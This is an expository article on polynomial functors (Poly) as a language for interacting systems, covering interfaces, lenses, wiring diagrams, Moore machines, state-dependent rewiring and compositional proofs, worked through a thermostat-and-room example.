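# Polynomial functors (Poly) as a mathematical language for interacting systems

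## Polynomials as interfaces, and the maps between them

Poly is a mathematical language for interacting systems. It describes which outputs a system can show, which inputs it can accept at each output, and how the outputs of some systems become the inputs of others. Its expressions look like polynomials from school algebra, such as y² + 3y + 2, and they add and multiply the same way. The mathematician David Spivak proposed it for this purpose in *Poly* (2020), and he and Nelson Niu have since written a textbook on it. Poly is also used in research that aims at mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems.

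Engineers usually draw interacting systems as boxes joined by fixed wires. Spivak wanted a setting in which the wiring could change. The 2020 paper mentions a company that changes its supplier and a material whose bonds break under too much force. A Topos Institute document from the same year, prepared for the US Air Force's research office, adds a GPS unit going offline and a robot opening its eyes. In each case, the systems' current states affect both what kind of signal can pass between them and what the signal contains.

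A set is a collection of distinct elements, and a function from a set A to a set B assigns each element of A exactly one element of B. A category consists of objects, maps between them, and a rule for composing maps. Each object has an identity map, which leaves any map it is composed with unchanged. Sets and functions form a category called Set. A functor sends the objects and maps of one category to objects and maps of another (or the same) category and preserves composition.

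If A has m elements and B has n, there are nᵐ functions from A to B, which is why mathematicians write B^A for the set of these functions. The formula also holds when either set is empty. There is exactly one function from the empty set to any set, since there are no elements to assign, and there are no functions from a non-empty set to the empty set.

### Positions and directions

For any set A, the functor y^A sends each set X to X^A, the set of functions from A to X. If A has two elements, this functor is y², which sends X to the set of ordered pairs of elements of X. If A is empty, it is y⁰, which sends every set to a one-element set, so y⁰ is the constant functor 1.

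A polynomial functor is a sum of such powers:

p = Σ y^{p[i]}, with i running over a set I.

Here p[i] is a set for each i, and the sum is a disjoint union, so identical terms stay separate. Niu and Spivak (2023), in *Polynomial Functors*, the free draft of their textbook, call the elements of I the positions of p and the elements of p[i] the directions of p at i. Coefficients are shorthand for repeated terms. Written out in full, y² + 3y + 2 is y² + y + y + y + y⁰ + y⁰, so it has six positions: one with two directions, three with one direction, and two with none. These sets can also be infinite. The polynomial ℕy^ℝ has a position for every natural number and, at each position, a direction for every real number.

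An element of p(X), the result of applying p to a set X, is a position together with a label from X for each direction there. Formally, it is a pair (i, g), where i is a position and g is a function from p[i] to X. For example, if p = y² + 3y + 2 and X = {a, b}, the y² term gives four elements, one for each of the labellings aa, ab, ba and bb. The three y terms give two each, and the two constants give one each, because a position without directions has nothing to label. The total is 4 + 6 + 2 = 12, which is also the value of the ordinary polynomial at y = 2. A one-element set gives 6, one element for each position, which is why p(1) denotes the set of positions in the literature. The empty set gives 2, the number of positions without directions.

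A functor must act on functions as well as on sets. Given a function h from X to Y, p relabels each element (i, g) by keeping the position i and applying h to every label.

### Reading a polynomial as an interface

A polynomial can model a system's interface. Each position represents an output or configuration that the system can show, and each direction at that position represents an input that the system can receive there. The polynomial then lists everything that can happen at the system's boundary.

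An eye that receives one of four images when open, and only darkness when shut, has the interface y⁴ + y. The term y⁴ represents the open position, whose four directions are the possible images, and y represents the shut position, whose one direction is darkness.

A shut eye with interface y still receives a signal at every moment, although the signal carries no information. If the second term were y⁰ = 1 instead, no input could arrive, and a system that reached that position would be stuck there. The term 1 does suit Niu and Spivak's coin jar, y⁴ + 1, which takes a penny, a nickel, a dime or a quarter when its slot is open and nothing when its slot is closed. Their stopwatch app has the interface y + 2y² because it offers only a start button at zero, lap and stop while running, and start and reset when stopped.

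If every position has the same set of directions, the polynomial is a monomial, By^A. Such a system always outputs an element of B and takes an input from A. A thermostat that reads a temperature from a set T and switches a heater on or off has the interface 2y^T. Monomials cover the older box-and-wire picture but not the eye, which can receive four images in one position and only one signal in another. Spivak's example of a changing interface is a robot with the polynomial y^{A₁A₂} + y + By. In one mode it takes a pair of inputs, in another it takes only an uninformative signal, and in the remaining modes it outputs an element of B and also takes only an uninformative signal.

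An interface leaves out the mechanism behind the boundary. The polynomial y⁴ + y does not determine when the eye opens. That requires internal states and a rule for updating them, which a Moore machine supplies. The notation also assumes that the available inputs depend only on the position. Niu and Spivak defend this by arguing that an outside observer should be able to notice if the system starts accepting different inputs, so the position must have changed too. That seems reasonable for an eye, but less so for a server that stops processing requests while looking exactly as it did before. The modeller can still describe such a server, but only by counting the ignored requests as inputs that it accepts and that have no effect.

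### Lenses

The maps of Poly are called dependent lenses, or lenses for short. A lens f from p to q consists of a function f₁ that sends each position i of p to a position f₁(i) of q and, for each i, a function that sends each direction of q at f₁(i) back to a direction of p at i. These functions don't have to satisfy any other conditions.

Suppose the eye faces a screen that displays one of four images whether the eye is open or not. From the screen's side, the interface is y⁴, with one position and four directions. A lens from y⁴ + y to y⁴ must send both open and shut to the only position in y⁴. On directions, it can return each image unchanged when the eye is open and turn all four into darkness when it is shut. The screen doesn't have to change when the eye shuts, because the lens discards the image. There are 4⁴ × 1⁴ = 256 lenses from y⁴ + y to y⁴, and the other 255 rearrange or merge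 images when the eye is open.

A lens from p to q maps in both directions because p is the inner interface and q is the outer one. The inner system's output must pass outward before anyone can respond to it, and the response must come back in a form the inner system can accept. Spivak offered a second reading in *Poly* (2021), a talk at the Topos Institute, in which each position is a decision and its directions are the options. The lens assigns each decision of p to a decision of q, and the option chosen there is mapped back to an option for the original decision.

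Two positions can have different backward functions even when the forward function sends them to the same position. Niu and Spivak give the coin jar an owner with three moods. A needy owner can save or spend, a greedy one can accept, reject or ask for more, and a content one can count or rest. The forward function sends the needy and greedy moods to the open jar and the content mood to the closed jar. When a nickel drops in, the backward function sends it to "save" if the owner is needy and to "ask for more" if the owner is greedy. The closed jar receives no coins, so the backward function for the content mood is the only function from the empty set to the set of "count" and "rest".

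The two-way shape follows from the definition of a functor, and nobody had to add it for the sake of modelling. The standard notion of a map between functors is a natural transformation: for every set X, a function from p(X) to q(X) that is compatible with relabelling. Consider the simplest case, from y^A to y^B. The transformation has to turn any labelling of A into a labelling of B, by a method that works for all possible sets of labels. Use A itself as the set of labels, and label each element of A with its own name. The output is a labelling of B by elements of A, in other words a function φ from B to A. Compatibility with relabelling settles every other case: an element b of B must get whatever label φ(b) had. So maps from y^A to y^B are functions from B to A, and the arrow has turned round because A and B are exponents. This argument is a case of the Yoneda lemma, a basic theorem of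 category theory. For general polynomials the map out of a sum splits into one map for each term, and each of these has to pick a term of q to land in. That gives

Poly(p, q) ≅ Π Σ p[i]^{q[j]},

with the product over the positions i of p and the sum over the positions j of q. Read aloud, the formula is the definition of a lens: for each i, a choice of j and a function from q[j] to p[i].

The composite of a lens from p to q and a lens from q to r applies the two position functions in order, then sends directions of r back through q to p. With this composition, polynomial functors and lenses form the category Poly.

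Lenses to and from the polynomial y, which has one position and one direction, come up constantly. A lens from y to p picks a position of p. A lens from p to y picks one direction at every position of p, which leaves no input to be chosen from outside. There are four lenses from the eye's interface to y, one for each image that somebody might fix in front of the eye.

The definition is simpler for monomials. A lens from By^A to Dy^C is a function from B to D together with a function from B × C to A. The name "lens" comes from functional programming, where programmers call these functions "get" and "put" and use them to work with one field of a larger record. "Get" extracts the field, and "put" takes the old record and a new value and returns the new record. Spivak's 2020 paper also includes definitions of polynomials and lenses, each only a few lines long, in Idris, a programming language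 whose types can depend on values.

### Counting lenses

For finite polynomials the formula reduces to arithmetic, and counting all the maps is a good test of whether one understands the definition. Spivak's paper uses the pair p = y² + 3y + 2 and q = y⁵ + 1. The polynomial q has two positions, one with five directions and one with none. A map from p to q assigns each of the six positions of p a position of q and a backward function on directions, and the six choices are independent.

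A lens can send the position of p that has two directions to either y⁵ or the constant term. Sending it to y⁵ requires a function from a five-element set to a two-element set, and there are 2⁵ = 32 of them. Sending it to the constant term requires a function from the empty set to the two-element set, and there is only one. This gives 33 possibilities for that position.

Each of the three positions with a single direction has 2 possibilities. If the position is sent to y⁵, there is only one backward function, because all five directions must map to that single direction. If it is sent to the constant, there is also only one.

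The two positions without directions cannot map to y⁵, because its five directions would have nothing to map back to. Each can map to the constant term in one way.

The total is 33 · 2 · 2 · 2 · 1 · 1 = 264.

A quicker way to count the lenses is to note that a position with n directions has q(n) possibilities, where q is the target polynomial, so the count is q(2) · q(1)³ · q(0)². The same method in the opposite direction, from y⁵ + 1 to y² + 3y + 2, gives p(5) · p(0) = 42 · 2 = 84. No lens goes from y³ + 1 to y⁴, as in one of Niu and Spivak's exercises, because the constant term is a position with no directions, and the four directions of y⁴ would have to map back to directions there. In terms of interfaces, no lens can present a system that may shut itself off completely as one that always takes input.

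### Where Poly came from

Niu and Spivak trace polynomial functors to the mathematician André Joyal, and computer scientists arrived at them independently. In 2003 Michael Abbott, Thorsten Altenkirch and Neil Ghani studied them under the name "containers", as a way to describe data types. A container has shapes, and each shape has slots to fill with data. Lists are the standard example. Their polynomial, 1 + y + y² + y³ + ⋯, has one shape for each length, and applying it to a set A gives all finite lists with entries from A. In 2012 Nicola Gambino and Joachim Kock published a general treatment that allows many variables.

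The terminology here clashes with that of the container literature, which uses "positions" for the slots that we call "directions". In *The Polynomial Abacus*, Spivak (2021) called the renaming a hard decision. One of his reasons for it was that in a dynamical system, a position is naturally a point and a direction is a vector at that point.

In 2020, Spivak proposed using Poly for systems that rewire themselves. He and Joshua Tan had already treated such systems in 2017, under the name "mode-dependence", with machinery they built for the purpose. In the 2020 paper, Spivak calls that presentation "fairly ad hoc" and recasts it in Poly, where most of the operations it needs are already available. In his February 2021 talk, Spivak said he had first tried to understand the world through databases but found that interacting processes did not fit. He said he then moved on to machines joined by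 wires, and later began to doubt that the wires should stay the same forever.

The textbook began in 2020 as joint work with David Jaz Myers on categories and dynamical systems. According to its preface, the two strands soon seemed better suited to separate volumes, and Myers wrote his own. Niu and Spivak taught a course from their draft in the summer of 2021, livestreamed from the Topos Institute, and a follow-up workshop took place in early 2024. Two awards from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) supported the book; AFOSR and Honeywell had supported the 2020 paper. According to the preface, at least twelve of the 59 talks at a 2022 conference on applied category theory referred to Poly or its close relatives, which suggests interest among category theorists but not yet use by engineers. The finished book, Niu and Spivak (2025), has 488 pages, and Cambridge University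 Press lists publication dates of 27 September and 16 October 2025.

The term "polynomial functor" has other meanings. In algebra it usually refers to a functor between categories of vector spaces that acts on linear maps by polynomial formulas in their matrix entries, such as the one sending a space V to V ⊗ V. That subject has a separate literature, which does not involve interfaces. The *polynomial functor* entry on nLab, a category theory wiki, mentions another use in homotopy theory. In computer science, some authors count the functor that sends a set to its collection of finite subsets as polynomial, although it is not a sum of powers of y.

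## Connecting systems with wiring diagrams

A modeller builds a working system by putting a Moore machine behind each interface and connecting the interfaces. In Poly, the machines and the connections are both lenses, and composing them gives the behaviour of the whole system.

### Moore machines as lenses

A Moore machine has a set S of states, a set B of outputs and a set A of inputs. A function from S to B gives the output for each state, and a function from S × A to S gives the next state from the current state and the input. The output at each step depends only on the current state, so an input can affect the output only from the next step onwards.

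These two functions are the forward and backward parts of a lens from Sy^S to By^A. In Sy^S, the coefficient S is the set of states the machine may be in now, and the exponent S is the set of states it may move to.

Computer scientists usually write the same data as a function from S to p(S), where p = By^A, and call it a coalgebra. This function assigns each state its output and, for every input, the next state. Spivak prefers the lens because it keeps the machine inside Poly, where the other operations are available. A small drawback is that {4, 6}y^{4, 6} and {3, 5}y^{6, 7} are isomorphic in Poly, although only the first has the same elements as positions and as directions. Niu and Spivak add structure to Sy^S that matches each direction with the position representing the same state, and they need it once a machine runs for more than one step.

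This definition also works for interfaces that are not monomials. For any polynomial p, a lens from Sy^S to p assigns each state a position of p and a next state for each direction at that position. The machine needs no rule for inputs it cannot currently receive. For instance, the eye with interface y⁴ + y could have two states, open and shut. Suppose it shuts after a bright flash, stays open after any of the other three images, and reopens after one step of darkness. This eye is a lens from 2y² to y⁴ + y, with four possible inputs in the open state and one in the shut state.

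Niu and Spivak show the benefit with a program that reads a file one character at a time. As an ordinary Moore machine, the program needs a rule for new requests that arrive while it is reading. In their improved version, it accepts a start and an end point when it is ready, and only the command "advance" when it is busy. Their robot on a 7 × 7 grid has nine moves in the interior, including staying put, but only four in a corner, so no command can send it off the edge.

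### Putting systems side by side

The parallel product combines two interfaces into one:

p ⊗ q = Σ Σ y^{p[i] × q[j]},

with i running over the positions of p and j over the positions of q. A position of p ⊗ q is a pair of positions, and a direction is a pair of directions, one for each system. Coefficients multiply and so do exponents. An example from Spivak's 2020 paper is (y³ + y) ⊗ (y² + 1) = y⁶ + y² + 2.

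In the ordinary product of polynomials, the exponents add, so a direction is an input to one interface or the other. This suits a single machine that has two sets of controls and receives input from only one of them at each step. With ⊗, both systems receive an input at every step.

The operation also applies to lenses. It combines machines Sy^S → p and Ty^T → q into a machine STy^{ST} → p ⊗ q, whose state is a pair containing one state from each. The two machines update independently, each on its own input.

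The constant term 2 in the example represents two positions without directions. A system that reaches one of them halts every system beside it, because a direction for the pair consists of one direction from each system. All the parts also move in step, which is a strong assumption for systems such as computers on a network. A modeller can relax this assumption by multiplying an interface by y, which adds one direction to every position. The machine can treat that direction as "nothing happened" and keep its state.

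### Wiring diagrams

A wiring diagram shows each system as a box, with inputs entering on the left and outputs leaving on the right. A larger box around them represents the whole system. Every box stands for a monomial. The wires determine which inner outputs leave the outer box, and whether each inner input comes from another box, the same box, or the outside.

This is the information in a lens from the parallel product of the inner interfaces to the outer interface. Its forward part computes the outer output from the inner outputs. Its backward part takes the inner outputs and the outer input and computes an input for every inner box. With two machines inside, the complete system is the composite

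STy^{ST} → p ⊗ q → r.

The first lens contains the machines and the second contains the wiring, so connecting systems means composing lenses. An engineer can swap one machine for another with the same interface without changing the wiring. The outer box can also serve as an inner box in a larger diagram.

Most lenses are not wiring diagrams, even between monomials. Spivak (2026) points out in *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* that wires can only select and copy values. A lens can also calculate with the values that pass through it.

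### A thermostat and a room

Spivak's standard diagram has a controller and a "plant", which may be a power plant or a car. The plant receives one input from outside and one from the controller, and its output goes both to the outside and back to the controller. A thermostat and a room fit this pattern. Take

- A = {window open, window shut},
- B = {heat, off},
- C = {cold, hot}.

The controller has the interface By^C. Its states are the elements of B, and it outputs its current state. Its next state is "heat" after it receives "cold" and "off" after it receives "hot".

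The room has the interface Cy^{AB}, since it receives both a window position and a heater setting. Its states are the elements of C, and it outputs its current state. It becomes hot when the heater is set to "heat" and the window is shut, becomes cold when the heater is set to "off" and the window is open, and otherwise stays as it is.

Side by side, the two interfaces have 2 × 2 = 4 positions. Each position has 2 × 4 = 8 directions, because the controller can receive two inputs and the room four. The outer interface is Cy^A, with the temperature as output and the window as input. The wiring is therefore a lens

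By^C ⊗ Cy^{AB} = 4y⁸ → Cy^A = 2y².

On positions, the wiring diagram's map sends (b, c) to c, so the heater setting b stays inside the outer box. On directions, it takes b, c and a window position a, and sends c to the controller and the pair (a, b) to the room.

Each of the four positions has 2 · 8² = 128 possibilities by the counting rule for lenses, so there are 128⁴ = 268,435,456 lenses from 4y⁸ to 2y². If every wire must carry elements of the right set, exactly one of these lenses is a wiring diagram, because A, B and C have one source each. Another lens swaps "cold" and "hot" on the way to the controller, which produces a thermostat that heats a hot room.

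Composing the machines with the wiring gives a lens 4y⁴ → 2y², which is a Moore machine with four states. The first row of the table below starts from (off, cold) with the window shut. The wiring sends "cold" to the controller, whose next state is "heat". It sends "shut" and "off" to the room, which stays cold. The next state is therefore (heat, cold).

| State (heater, room) | Output | Next state, window shut | Next state, window open |
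|---|---|---|---|
| off, cold | cold | heat, cold | heat, cold |
| heat, cold | cold | heat, hot | heat, cold |
| heat, hot | hot | off, hot | off, hot |
| off, hot | hot | off, hot | off, cold |

With the window shut, the system goes from (off, cold) through (heat, cold) and (heat, hot) to (off, hot), where it stays. The outputs are cold, cold, and then hot from the third step on. With the window open, the system moves to (heat, cold) and stays there. If somebody opens the window for one step after the system has settled at (off, hot), the outputs are hot, cold, cold, hot.

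In the state (heat, hot) the heater is still on although the room is already hot. The delay arises because a Moore machine's output depends only on its present state. The same property keeps the feedback loop from being circular. The controller and the room each have an input that depends on the other's output, but both outputs are settled before either machine receives an input.

The controller has no memory, since its next state depends only on its latest input. The room does have memory, but it can be built from a memoryless machine by adding a wire. This machine has the interface Cy^{ABC} and computes the next temperature from the window, the heater and a temperature it receives as input. Connecting its output to that third input gives the room. Niu and Spivak cite a theorem that all such systems arise from memoryless ones in this way.

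Larger networks are built the same way. To build Conway's Game of Life, Niu and Spivak give every cell of an infinite grid the interface 2y²⁵⁶. Each cell outputs "live" or "dead" and receives one of 256 patterns of its eight neighbours. The wiring is a lens from the parallel product of all the cells' interfaces to y, so the whole system receives no input from outside.

### When the wiring depends on the state

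The wires in these examples never move. Spivak's simplest example of mode-dependence is a company that can buy widgets from either of two suppliers. If W is the set of widgets, each supplier has the interface Wy: it outputs a widget and receives no information. The company has the interface 2y^W, with one position for each supplier it might choose and a widget as its input. Nothing enters or leaves the whole, so the wiring is a lens

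2y^W ⊗ Wy ⊗ Wy → y.

The parallel product on the left is 2W²y^W. A lens from this polynomial to y assigns one direction to each position, so it is a function from 2 × W × W to W. Spivak's function sends (1, w₁, w₂) to w₁ and (2, w₁, w₂) to w₂. The company's output therefore determines which widget arrives, whereas a fixed wire would always deliver w₁ or always deliver w₂. If the company is a machine whose states determine that output, it can switch suppliers as it runs.

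In this version, the company always receives a widget, and only the source varies. In Niu and Spivak's version, one supplier provides gizmos and the other provides widgets, so the kind of input also varies and the company's interface becomes y^G + y^W.

Their model of a breaking bond uses both kinds of change. Two joined blocks each have the interface Fy^{F × F} + y^F, where F is a set of forces. While the bond holds, each block outputs a force on its neighbour and receives one force from the neighbour and one from outside. After the bond snaps, each block receives only the outside force. Each block snaps when the forces they exert on each other add up to 100 or more, so neither can snap alone. The lens must still specify what happens when only one block has snapped, because a lens covers every combination of positions, and only the machines' dynamics can show which combinations occur. Niu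 and Spivak fill in those cases arbitrarily.

### An interface made of wirings

In the supplier example, the rule for choosing a wiring is itself fixed. Spivak (2023), in *Dynamic organizational systems*, a talk on changing connections, asked what should happen if signals passing through a diagram could alter the diagram. For this the wiring needs a memory of its own, and Poly provides an interface for it, called the internal hom:

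[q, r] = Σ y^{Σ r[φ₁(j)]}.

The outer sum runs over all lenses φ from q to r, so a position of [q, r] is a way of wiring q into r. The sum in the exponent runs over the positions j of q, so a direction at φ is a position j of q together with a direction of r at φ₁(j). Given these two, φ computes everything else that flows along the wires in one step.

The internal hom [q, r] is defined by a one-to-one correspondence between lenses p ⊗ q → r and lenses p → [q, r]. A system p that interacts with q can therefore also be described as choosing how q connects to r. In Spivak's example, a person assembling a machine has the interface 2y, with the positions "separate" and "attach". One component, Xy, outputs elements of a set X, and another, y^X, receives them. Together the components have the interface Xy^X, and [Xy^X, y] is X^X y^X. Its positions are the functions from X to X, each of which turns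 what the first component outputs into what the second receives. "Attach" selects the function that leaves every element unchanged. "Separate" selects a constant function, so the second component receives a default value whatever the first outputs.

For the thermostat, [4y⁸, 2y²] is the monomial 2²⁸y⁸. It has a position for each of the 268,435,456 lenses and a direction for each combination of heater setting, temperature and window. A machine with this interface and only one state is a fixed wiring. Another machine has two states, "connected" and "cut". In "connected" it outputs the usual wiring, and in "cut" it outputs a wiring that always sends "off" to the room. It moves to "cut" when the controller outputs "heat" with the window open, and back to "connected" when the window is shut. If the window is open from the start, the room stays cold as before, but "heat" reaches it for only one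 step.

Each box still keeps the same polynomial for as long as the system runs. In *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties*, Spivak removes this restriction with "polynomial trees", in which each exchange of an output and an input determines the polynomial for the next step. His example is a client of a server. At first the client can only try to log in or quit, and a login attempt can succeed or fail, so its interface is y² + 1. After a successful login it can send queries, write data or log out. The tree rules out a query before the login, which one large polynomial listing all of these actions would not do.

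### Learning systems

A system that learns changes how it responds to data, so researchers have also used the internal hom to describe learning. In 2019 Brendan Fong, Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras defined a "learner" from A to B as a set of parameters with three functions. One computes an output from an input, one updates the parameters after a training example, and one sends a corrected input back to the preceding learner. Spivak (2021), in *Learners' Languages*, proved that these are exactly the machines with interface [Ay^A, By^B] whose states are the parameters. Shapiro and Spivak (2022), in *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories*, showed that joining two learners that use gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, gives another gradient-descent learner. They also modelled a prediction market that weights its forecasters by trust. If two equally trusted forecasters put the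 chance of rain at 80% and 40%, the market's forecast is 60%, and after rain their shares of the trust become 2/3 and 1/3. A market made of smaller markets updates in the same way as a single market containing all the forecasters.

These results redescribe known methods. The trust rule is Bayes' rule, and gradient-descent learners fit together because of the chain rule from calculus. Shapiro and Spivak call their framework an "accounting system". They hope for theorems in which a well-understood system would run a less familiar one, but leave these to future work. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) goes further in unifying methods. One construction yields both gradient descent and Newton's method. The same diagram of connected particles yields a discrete heat equation if the state stores only positions, and a discrete wave equation if it also stores momenta.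 The paper's new theorems concern the construction and the mechanical systems it produces. None of this work predicts how fast a network will learn or how well it will perform. Its practical use so far is in assembling systems from parts. The theorems guarantee that a training rule defined part by part gives a consistent rule for the whole, and the 2026 construction turns a network into an explicit state machine that a computer can run.

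## Behaviour over time, chance and proof

A lens from Sy^S to an interface describes a single step of a machine. To describe a longer run, or prove something about it, we have to join steps together using Poly's composition product ◁.

### One step after another

To compute p ◁ q, substitute q for the variable y in p. For example,

(y² + y) ◁ (y³ + 1) = (y³ + 1)² + (y³ + 1) = y⁶ + 3y³ + 2.

A position of p ◁ q consists of a position of p and, for each direction there, a position of q. A direction of p ◁ q consists of a direction of p followed by a direction at the position of q that it leads to. In the example, the term y² has two directions, and each can lead to y³ or to 1. If both lead to y³, there are 3 + 3 = 6 combined directions, which gives y⁶. If only one does, there are three, and this happens in two cases, which gives 2y³. If neither does, there are none, which gives 1. The term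 y has one direction, so it adds another y³ and another 1.

The order of substitution matters, since (y³ + 1) ◁ (y² + y) is y⁶ + 3y⁵ + 3y⁴ + y³ + 1, while (y² + y) ◁ (y³ + 1) is y⁶ + 3y³ + 2. Substituting y into a polynomial, or a polynomial into y, leaves the polynomial unchanged, so y stands for a run of no steps.

A position of p ◁ p is a two-step plan. It specifies an output now and, for each possible input, the next output. Spivak compares such plans to strategies in a game, where the system chooses positions and an opponent chooses directions.

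The thermostat and room together have the outer interface 2y², with the temperature as output and the window as input. Two steps give

2y² ◁ 2y² = 2(2y²)² = 8y⁴.

There are eight plans because there are two choices for the first output, two for the output after "shut" and two for the output after "open". Each plan has four directions, one for each history of two window positions.

In state (off, hot), the system's plan is "output hot, then hot if the window was shut and cold if it was open". The directions also determine where the system ends up. If the window is shut at both steps, the system returns to (off, hot). If it is shut and then open, the system ends in (off, cold). If it is open at the first step, the system ends in (heat, cold), whether the window is then shut or open.

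The state (heat, hot) also outputs "hot" now, but its plan continues with "hot" whether the window is open or closed. An observer can therefore tell the two hot states apart by opening the window for one step. The two cold states also have different plans, so the four states correspond to four different plans out of the eight.

### Comonoids and categories

Applying a machine's lens φ: Sy^S → p at both steps gives a lens φ ◁ φ from Sy^S ◁ Sy^S to p ◁ p. However, a position of Sy^S ◁ Sy^S is a state and any assignment of a second state to each direction. With four states there are 4 · 4⁴ = 1,024 positions, and in most of them the machine moves to one state and then continues from a different one.

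Two more lenses are needed. "Do nothing" goes from Sy^S to y and picks, at each state, the direction that leads back to that state. "Take two steps" goes from Sy^S to Sy^S ◁ Sy^S. It sends each state to the assignment in which the machine continues from the state it has just moved to, and it combines a move from s to t and then a move from t to u into a single move from s to u.

These lenses satisfy two conditions. Doing nothing before or after a move leaves it unchanged, and three moves combine to the same result however one groups them. A polynomial with two such lenses is a comonoid for ◁. The name comes from monoids, which have a neutral element and a rule for combining two elements into one. A comonoid reverses the arrows, so one map splits the object into two copies and another discards it.

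The grouping condition guarantees a single well-defined lens for n steps, for every n. Niu and Spivak use the two-step version on a machine that outputs the decimal digits of 1/7 with a zero before each one. They run it two steps at a time and keep only the second output, which removes the zeros without changing the machine.

Danel Ahman and Tarmo Uustalu proved in 2016 that comonoids for ◁ are exactly small categories, meaning categories whose objects and maps form sets. The positions of the comonoid are the objects of the category, and the directions at a position are the maps out of that object. "Do nothing" supplies the identity maps, and "take two steps" determines where each map ends and how to compose two of them. The comonoid's conditions then become the usual laws of a category.

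Under this correspondence, Sy^S is the category with exactly one map from each state to each state. Other categories can serve as more restrictive state systems. The polynomial y² + y, for instance, can describe a bond with an intact state, where it can stay intact or break, and a broken state, where it can only stay broken. No machine built on this comonoid can mend the bond, whatever inputs it receives. A category can also have several maps between the same two objects, and then the composite map can record how the system got from one state to the other. Spivak points out that with Sy^S, the composite records only where the system ended up.

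One can use the cofree comonoid on p instead of a separate lens for every n. Its positions are plans without a last step, and the directions at a plan are all the finite input histories.

### A proof about the thermostat

Suppose the window stays shut, and count the start as step 0. Then the room is hot from step 2 on, whatever state the system starts in. Assume-guarantee reasoning derives this from three facts, each about one machine alone:

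- Controller: if it receives "cold" at step n, it outputs "heat" at step n + 1.
- Warming: if the room receives "heat" and "shut" at step n, it is hot at step n + 1.
- Holding: if the room is hot and receives "shut" at step n, it is hot at step n + 1.

If the room is hot at step 0, it stays hot at every later step by the holding guarantee. If it is cold at step 0, the wiring sends "cold" to the controller, which outputs "heat" at step 1. The wiring then sends "heat" to the room, so the room is hot at step 2 by the warming guarantee and stays hot by the holding guarantee. Step 2 is the earliest step at which the claim holds, because the room is still cold at step 1 if the system starts at (off, cold).

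Each machine's guarantee relies on the other machine's output, but the argument isn't circular because every guarantee about step n + 1 depends only on step n.

Following all four states through the transition table would be quicker for a system this small. But twenty two-state machines have more than a million joint states, while the number of local guarantees can grow with the number of machines. The guarantees also still hold when a part is replaced by one that behaves the same. For example, the proof still works with a thermostat that counts how often it has switched on but is otherwise unchanged in its behaviour.

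Poly supplies the composite machine but not the three guarantees. Somebody has to find the right guarantees and check that the machines satisfy them. For example, if the room loses heat whenever the heater is off, even with the window shut, the holding guarantee fails and the output cycles through cold, cold, hot, hot forever, although the interfaces, the wiring and the controller are unchanged.

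### Programs as trees of calls

*Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (Aberlé, April 2026) presents a method for having a computer assemble a proof about a whole program from proofs about its parts. Dependent type theory lets types depend on values, as in the programming language Idris, and treats a proof as a program that a computer can check.

Here a position is an argument that one program passes when it calls another, and the directions at that position are the possible results. This matches the usual reading from the caller's side, since the caller outputs the argument and receives the result. A lens from p to q is a program that answers each call to p by making exactly one call to q. Its forward function computes the argument for q, and its backward function converts q's result into a result for p.

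Most programs make no calls or several, and later calls depend on earlier results. The free monad on q covers all these cases. Its positions are trees. Each node is either a call to q, with a branch for each possible result, or a leaf, where the program stops. Every path through a tree is finite. The directions at a tree are its leaves. While q ◁ q contains only trees that are two calls deep, the free monad allows paths of different lengths.

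In Aberlé's definition, a module that implements p using q is a lens from p to the free monad on q. An argument for p selects a tree of calls to q, and each leaf of that tree determines a result. If another module implements q using r, replacing every call to q with the tree of calls to r that answers it gives a module that implements p using r.

Aberlé's main example is "fold", a general procedure for working through a list. On an empty list, fold calls a "base" module. On a non-empty list, it folds everything after the first element, then calls a "step" module with the first element and that result. Fold appends one list to another when the base module returns the second list and the step module puts one element in front of the result. Appending [3] to [1, 2] produces [3], then [2, 3], then [1, 2, 3]. Another module joins a list of lists, using "append" as its step.

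A specification is a dependent polynomial over an interface. It gives a precondition for each argument and, if the precondition holds, a postcondition for each result. To verify a module, the programmer proves that it meets the precondition of every call it makes, and that its result satisfies its postcondition if all the replies satisfy theirs.

Aberlé proves that verifications compose along wiring diagrams in the same way as the programs do. The boxes in these diagrams are modules, and the wires show which module calls which. Composing the verifications of the individual boxes gives a verification of the whole program. Aberlé wrote the entire framework in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs. To verify "append", the programmer proves one fact about the base and one about the step, and a general proof about "fold" supplies the induction over the length of the list.

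Running a module requires a machine that answers its calls. Aberlé uses Mealy machines, whose output can depend on the current input as well as the state. In Poly, a machine that answers calls to q is a Moore machine with the interface [q, y]. Its output is a lens from q to y, which fixes a result for every possible call, and its input is the call that was made. Sophie Libkind and Spivak studied the general case in *Pattern Runs on Matter* (2025). The "pattern" is a terminating tree from a free monad, and the "matter" is an unending plan from a cofree comonoid. Running the pattern on the matter means following a path through the tree while the matter supplies the reply to each call. Aberlé proves that a verified module running on a verified machine gives another verified machine.

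The example is a machine that stores two numbers, starting with 0 and 1. At each call it returns the first number x and replaces the pair (x, y) with (y, x + y), so it outputs 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. The proof uses the invariant that the stored numbers are always consecutive Fibonacci numbers. However, the postcondition in the Agda code requires only that each output be some Fibonacci number, so a machine that always returned 0 would also satisfy it. The specification for "append" is much tighter, since it determines the resulting list completely.

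These are small textbook programs, and the programmer has to write the local proofs, since Aberlé leaves automation to future work. An appendix extends the framework to modules that call two others at the same time. No wire in such a diagram can feed two places at once, which prevents two parts of a program from racing to use the same resource. The extension also allows specifications that compare two modules, for example that the output of one does not depend on the input to the other. Aberlé suggests that methods like these will matter more as software comes to rely on opaque components such as machine learning models. The theorem would let a programmer assume a postcondition for such a component, but not establish that the component satisfies it.

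### Adding chance

If the heater sometimes fails to light, it is no longer true that the room is always hot from step 2 on, so a useful claim would have to give a probability. *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* (Smithe, 2022) defines random systems on polynomial interfaces, in discrete or continuous time. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) uses the discrete-time version to define agents.

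In the 2024 definition, each state still determines a position, but a state and a direction now determine a probability distribution over next states. The output stays deterministic so that the state determines which inputs the system can accept. To model a noisy output, Smithe makes the position part of the state, so that the random update can set it.

Suppose the thermostat's heater warms a cold room with probability 0.9 at each step when it is set to "heat" and the window is shut. Starting from (off, cold), the probability that the room is hot is 0.9 at step 2, 0.99 at step 3, and in general 1 − 0.1ⁿ⁻¹ at step n for n ≥ 2. The wiring is unchanged, but the warming guarantee now includes a probability, which the proof has to track at every step.

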